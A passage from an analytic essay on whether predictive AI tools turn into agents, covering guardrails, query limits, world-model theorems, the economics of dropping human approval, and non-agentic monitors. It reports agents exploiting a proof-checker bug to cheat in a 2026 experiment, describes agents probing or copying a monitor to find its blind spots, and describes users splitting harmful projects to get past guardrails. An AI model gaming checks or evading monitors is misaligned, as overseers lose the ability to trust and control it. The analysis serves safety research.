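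*Tools want to become agents* argues that the push towards agency might come from the tool's own advice. The AI itself is an unusually effective resource for someone who asks it for the best plan, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. This argument applies to systems that recommend plans, and people can reject the recommendation. But if someone asked an honest predictor whether an agent would do the job better, it would often have to answer yes.

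### Ways to prevent the conversion

Operators could limit how many questions each user may ask. If the predictor outputs only probabilities, getting text out of it is slow. With 32 possible characters, finding the most likely next one by repeatedly halving the list takes five questions, so a plan of 1,000 characters takes 5,000. At a limit of 100 questions a day, getting the whole plan would take 50 days.

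Planning takes far fewer questions. An ordinary language model could suggest eight options for each of 20 steps, and the script would need only 160 questions to score them. A hospital that asked once a day about each of the 227 drugs in short supply in the United States last June would ask more. A question limit strict enough to stop the trader would therefore stop the hospital too, and the trader could get around it by opening several accounts.

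Fornasiere and colleagues propose banning questions about what an agent would do. This ban is better targeted because it blocks the imitating script, but it does little against the planning script, which asks only factual questions, such as whether an order of 400 vials would prevent a shortage. In that case, protection depends mostly on the guardrail.

A guardrail that judges each answer separately can miss a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking questions. Bengio and colleagues allow the guardrail to consider earlier queries, and they mention keeping a running total of risk or resetting the total after each episode. A user can easily get around a total that resets by spreading the project over several episodes. Even a total that never resets fails if the operator cannot tell that two accounts belong to the same person.

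These measures also depend on the operator keeping the weights secret, because anyone with a copy can run it without a guardrail.

A law could restrict agents instead. *llms as a planning overhang*, a forum post about language models that plan but do not act, doubts this would work, because researchers enjoy building agents. It raises the concern that good planning tools will make agents suddenly much more powerful when they arrive, and suggests speeding up work on agents so that they arrive while the tools are still weak. Companies have since built agents, so that advice is mostly out of date. The concern about a sudden jump is still reasonable, because a much better predictor would improve every existing agent that could query it.

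A law would work better against companies that run agents for thousands of customers than against one person with a script. Genewein and colleagues add that AI development may move to countries with weaker rules.

*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* replies that this danger is not unique to tools, since people who know how to build an aligned agent could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned one. This is a good answer to anyone who cites conversion as a reason to prefer some other design, but it gives no reason to expect that building predictors would prevent people from building agents.

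### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

The usual case for agents is that they get more done. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that agents will also be better at prediction, because a system learns faster when it chooses what to look at, compute and try.

Suppose the hospital wants to find the lowest stock level, out of 1,024 possible levels, that lasts until the next delivery. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes ten tests, while testing levels at random takes roughly a thousand for the same precision. Branwen cites theoretical results of this kind, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error rate of ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

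Data that other people have collected also has gaps. Pharmacists almost never let a vital drug run out, so their records contain little about what happens when it does. Some successes are too rare to find by chance. A robot arm moving at random will hardly ever grip an object, so even a large record of its movements would teach a model very little about gripping. An agent can instead try its best guess, see how it fails and try again. In Branwen's best-known example, AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained networks to predict the moves of human players, then had the program play against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength.

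Branwen also gives a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that it plans far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses.

The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but the systems that developers actually build may differ from both. For instance, reward training made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. An agent that could forecast honestly might also have a reason to mislead. If it prefers full shelves, it may exaggerate the risk of a shortage even if it understands the true risk well.

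Many of Branwen's examples also involve much less agency than the word "agent" suggests. They include a network that gives more weight to some parts of its input, one that computes for longer on hard questions, and a training program that picks which examples to use next. These are choices, but none requires a preference about the world outside the computer. The hospital's search for the right stock level needs only a rule for testing the midpoint. AlphaGo is a stronger example because it learned from winning and losing, though only in a simulated game.

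### Search in code that people can read

LawZero proposes separating the component that predicts (the Predictor) from the code that acts (the scaffold). Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold search databases, run simulations and call other software according to written rules. The results would reach the Predictor only as information about the current question. Developers would contextualize new documents first, and would never train the Predictor on the effects of its searches on the world. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues also claim that probabilities can be turned into designs for experiments, which would make reinforcement-learning agents unnecessary for scientific discovery.

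A standard rule for choosing experiments shows how this could work. Let h be the hypothesis in question and H the uncertainty about it, measured in bits. The expected information from an experiment e is

H(h) − Σ P(o | e) · H(h | o, e)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. A trial that gives the right answer 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits on average, and one that is right 70% of the time provides 0.12. If the better trial costs $5,000 and the other $1,000, the cheap one provides slightly more information per dollar. The Predictor supplies the probabilities, and a short program does the rest.

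The program chooses actions to reduce uncertainty, so it does have a goal, though a modest one that people can inspect. Pursuing that goal can still lead to harm, since the most informative trial might withhold treatment from sick patients. The guardrail therefore has to check experiments as well as answers.

The number of predictions required is a bigger problem. To compare 100 possible experiments with two outcomes each, the program needs about 300 predictions. For each experiment, it must predict the chance of a positive result and what each of the two results would imply. A trained agent might pick a good experiment in a single step. Making 300 predictions would add little to the cost of a $5,000 trial, but it would be far too slow for deciding which web page to open next. The rule also looks only one step ahead, so it can miss experiments that are informative only in combination, and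 it doesn't generate the 100 candidates. Search in readable code should therefore compete well in laboratory science and badly in work that consists of thousands of small decisions.

Developers could train a component to choose the searches with less computation. Bengio and colleagues would permit this if the component's success meant making the Predictor more accurate, not having some other effect on the world. That condition is easy to meet when the component searches a fixed database, but harder when the search itself can change what is being predicted. If the component learned to ask 50 hospitals whether they were stockpiling, asking might prompt them to stockpile and make the shortage easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a Scientist AI that uses tools for later work.

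Predictors may also depend on agents for data. Genewein and colleagues expect developers to make up for a shortage of human text partly with data from AI systems that interact with simulations and the real world. They also discuss the abstraction barrier hypothesis, that a model trained on human writing may be unable to form really new concepts. A model trained only on texts from before Newton, they suggest, would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. If that is right, a system that learns from a fixed set of records could fall behind one that explores. But an experiment to test a new physical law takes the same time whoever designed it, which reduces the agent's advantage in speed. The Scientist AI's developers could also include new experimental results in its next training run.

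### Why agents need world models

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This holds however developers built or trained the agent, because the model can be recovered from the agent's choices alone.

The proof uses goals that offer the agent a choice. Suppose someone asks a purchasing agent to bring about one of two results: a supplier delivers on time in at most 60 of the next 100 orders, or in more than 60. A competent agent will aim for the more likely result, so its first action reveals which result is more likely. An observer can estimate how reliable the supplier is by changing the number and noting where the agent switches from one result to the other.

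For an agent that can handle goals with up to n steps, and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in an estimated probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points, and if n rises to 1,001, it is within about 2. Longer plans therefore require a more accurate model. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could extract one from its choices.

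The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and that the environment has a finite number of states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to less general agents.

The theorem starts from an agent's success and infers that the agent has a world model. It does not show that a system with a good world model must be an agent, and a system can have such a model without having a goal. Richens and colleagues mention safety proposals based on passive oracles, which they describe as essentially world models, and their proof does not count against these proposals.

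The result weakens the argument that agents could skip the hard work of learning how the world behaves, because training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model. But an agent might still be better at collecting the data. The experiments in *General agents contain world models* are mildly encouraging for passive learning. The agent learned from records of random actions in an environment with 20 states and five possible actions, and the model recovered from it became more accurate as the records grew longer. Random records work in an environment that small, but they would not teach a robot to grip objects.

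Richens and colleagues also suggest extracting world models from capable agents to make those agents safer. Developers might then get a predictor without training one separately. However, the method assumes that the agent is trying to achieve the goals it receives, so an agent that failed on purpose could produce a false model.

### Customers want finished work

Branwen's economic argument is that people want to arrive without driving, rather than get good advice about routes. Grey and Segerie (2025) repeat the argument in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, and call the incentives behind the move from tools to agents "inexorable". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, agrees that AI companies build agents because their users want them.

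Human approval also costs more, in relative terms, as AI gets faster. If people do a fraction h of the work and AI makes the rest s times faster, the time needed falls to

h + (1 − h)/s

of what it was. Suppose pharmacists' reviews take up 20% of the time spent on purchasing. When AI doubles the speed of everything else, removing the reviews makes the whole job 1.5 times faster. When AI makes everything else 100 times faster, removing them makes the job 26 times faster.

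A person working with an AI system may eventually do more harm than good. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a computer. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but from about 2007 players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Chess suits this argument unusually well, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and a chess program has no other aim.

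Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar judgement about AI in general in 2026. They think tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. They also think economic and military competition could override attempts to slow down, because countries and companies that adopt powerful technologies tend to grow at the expense of those that don't.

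They also give the opposite case, in which a large accident or a credible near miss could change public opinion, liability law and regulation so much that further steps become impossible in practice, even if they are still profitable. Branwen likewise accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Wibowo and Polyzos explain that errors matter more for agents because what would be a false statement in a chatbot's answer becomes a mistaken payment or a corrupted database once a system acts on it.

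Liability matters because much of the damage may fall on other people. With the earlier figures for the hospital's purchase orders, a review is worth its cost if a bad order would do more than about $286 of damage. If half the damage falls on other hospitals, a group that counts only its own losses will not pay for a review until the total exceeds $571. Making the group liable for all the damage lowers the threshold to $286 again. The law can therefore keep some human approval profitable, but not where a review costs more than all the harm it prevents.

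The economic argument is much stronger against requiring human approval than against using components without goals. A customer who wants full shelves without any effort can get them from a predictor and an ordering script, with no person involved and no learned goals. Some companies have still found it worthwhile to train on outcomes. Branwen gives the example of YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a person would watch to a reinforcement-learning method. A business that can measure what it wants in clicks or sales has a reason to train for that directly.

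### How to test what agency adds

An agent can do impressive work for reasons other than its agency. For example, a general-purpose model might use specialised biology models to help design new proteins, many of which work in the laboratory.

The agent's success might come from the general model's knowledge, from the specialised models or from its freedom to decide what to do next. To measure what that freedom added, researchers would have to compare the agent with a program that called the same models in a set order.

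Medical diagnosis would test Branwen's argument more directly, because it involves deciding what to find out. Suppose an AI and a group of physicians diagnose simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests, and the AI is right more often.

The physicians also choose their questions and tests, so the freedom to choose cannot explain the difference. The AI may know more medicine, choose better tests or draw better conclusions from the same results. A more informative study would run one model under three conditions: choosing its own tests, receiving the results of a standard set, and supplying only probabilities while a short program picks the most informative test. If the short program did as well as the model, hospitals could get the benefit of choosing tests without a diagnostic agent.

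AlphaGo's improvement doesn't isolate the effect of agency either, because self-play gave it a new objective as well as new data. Baek and colleagues' ordering game varied the model's autonomy but not its goals. AlphaGo shows that a system can become extremely capable by learning from its own actions, but not how much of that ability a goal-free predictor in a well-designed scaffold would lose.

### Monitoring other companies' agents

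If agents win most of the market, a non-agentic system could still check what they do. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a pragmatic option in case society builds very capable agents despite the risks. A company would buy the non-agentic system alongside its agent, so the system wouldn't have to do the agent's job better or more cheaply.

The monitor would still add to the cost, and would double it if it used as much computing power as the agent. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a company that paid double would be about six months behind one that didn't. Many companies could accept that, especially if their insurers or customers asked for a monitor.

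The monitor has to match the agent's ability only for some actions. Anyone who knows a hospital's size can see that an order for 10,000 vials is wrong, even without knowing how to run a pharmacy. But to catch a series of ordinary-looking trades that will corner a market in three months, the monitor has to predict the result about as well as the agent does. Even then, it doesn't need to be as good as the agent at finding plans. It can also have advantages that the agent lacks, such as more time for each decision or records of what other agents are doing.

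A monitor weaker than the agent can be safe if it blocks every action it can't evaluate, but it soon blocks too many harmless actions to be practical. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor blocks 95% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 harmful actions and about 2,000 harmless ones, so more than nineteen in twenty blocked actions are harmless. If the agent improves and the monitor doesn't, the monitor will be able to evaluate fewer actions and will block more of them. The company using the agent will then be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking or switch the monitor off. Monitors therefore have to keep up with agents for commercial reasons, even where blocking uncertain actions would be enough to keep people safe.

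An agent may also look for the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that can try 500 independent variations of a harmful action has a 39% chance of finding one that passes. Operators can make this much harder by stopping the agent and investigating after the first few blocked attempts. That doesn't help if the agent can predict the monitor's errors without testing them, for instance because it has a copy of the monitor.

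Genewein and colleagues recount an experiment from 2026 that shows why monitors need to recognise behaviour nobody planned for. Paglieri and colleagues had a group of AI agents prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon did the same. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. But they could not punish the cheats or call in the researchers, who think such a power could have contained the problem.

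The proof checker failed because its designers had not thought of this kind of cheating, but general-purpose models recognised it without special instructions. This is encouraging for monitors with broad knowledge. However, the agents that objected had not been built as neutral observers, and other agents might have persuaded them to join in. A Scientist AI would in principle have no stake in the result, which is the main reason to prefer it to another agent as a monitor.

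A monitor that can predict the effects of a very capable agent's actions could also choose such actions if someone put it in a planning loop. The company that runs the monitor would therefore have to guard its weights as carefully as the agent's.
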